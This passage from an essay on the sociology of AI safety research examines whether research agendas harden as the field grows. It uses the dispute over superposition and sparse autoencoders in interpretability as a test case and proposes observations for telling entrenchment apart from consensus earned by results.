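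If other researchers follow these laboratories, the most-cited papers may change quickly, which would suggest little entrenchment. But approaches that no large laboratory favors could still go unnoticed, so turnover among these papers is not enough to show that a field is open to new ideas.

### A founding assumption under challenge

A recent dispute shows how an assumption can persist even as research topics change. Many interpretability researchers have accepted superposition, the hypothesis that a neural network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If this is right, studying individual neurons is not very useful, and researchers first need to separate the concepts, often by training a second model called a sparse autoencoder.

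Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became a standard example of superposition, but Cammarata knows of no second published circuit like it and now thinks it has an ordinary explanation. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

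*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides partial support from language models. It reports that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In related work, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

The dispute provides evidence for both sides. An assumption that rested partly on a single example guided a fast-growing area for about six years, and researchers who relied on sparse autoencoders had little reason to look at the original neurons. But one of the people who introduced the example later challenged it. Jasmine Shone did the other study in an Anthropic training program, even though Anthropic had published influential work based on superposition. Trainees therefore don't always inherit a laboratory's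 assumptions. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and other researchers have had little time to test it.

### Could consolidation help?

AI safety may have too little shared knowledge rather than too much. According to one index of research agendas, people in the field do not know what others are working on, or which ideas others have abandoned and why. This can let bad agendas persist, because newcomers don't know that others have already tried them. Kuhn's argument that a shared paradigm helps researchers notice anomalies applies here too.

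Shared tests and records of failed projects would give most of these benefits without researchers having to agree on an agenda. Shared methods are riskier because they can build in an assumption, as sparse autoencoders did with superposition. Some consolidation would probably help AI safety, as long as researchers could still use the shared tests to show that a popular approach doesn't work.

### Telling hardening from earned agreement

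An agenda can keep its place because it works, so a stable list of top papers would not be enough to show harm. Hardening is harmful when an agenda keeps its people, money and citations regardless of how well it performs. These observations would help to separate the two:

| Observation | Harmful hardening | Agreement earned by results |
|---|---|---|
| An agenda's main prediction fails | Funders and newcomers keep choosing it for the same reasons | Researchers revise it or leave |
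| Two equally careful studies reach opposite conclusions about it | Researchers mostly cite the favorable one | Researchers cite and discuss both |
| Outsiders test its claims with their own methods | They often fail to confirm them, with little effect on the field | They usually confirm them |

The superposition dispute could provide such a test. If several independent groups confirm Cammarata's findings, and a few years later most new papers still assume superposition without addressing those findings, that would be strong evidence of harmful hardening. If the groups instead find that superposition explains their results better, it would deserve its place in the canon.

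Even clear evidence that early agendas had hardened would not show that growth was the cause. If growth is the cause, hardening should be worse in large areas such as interpretability than in small ones such as control, and it should get worse as an area grows. If researchers in small areas resist contrary results just as much, mentors, funders or shared assumptions are more likely causes.
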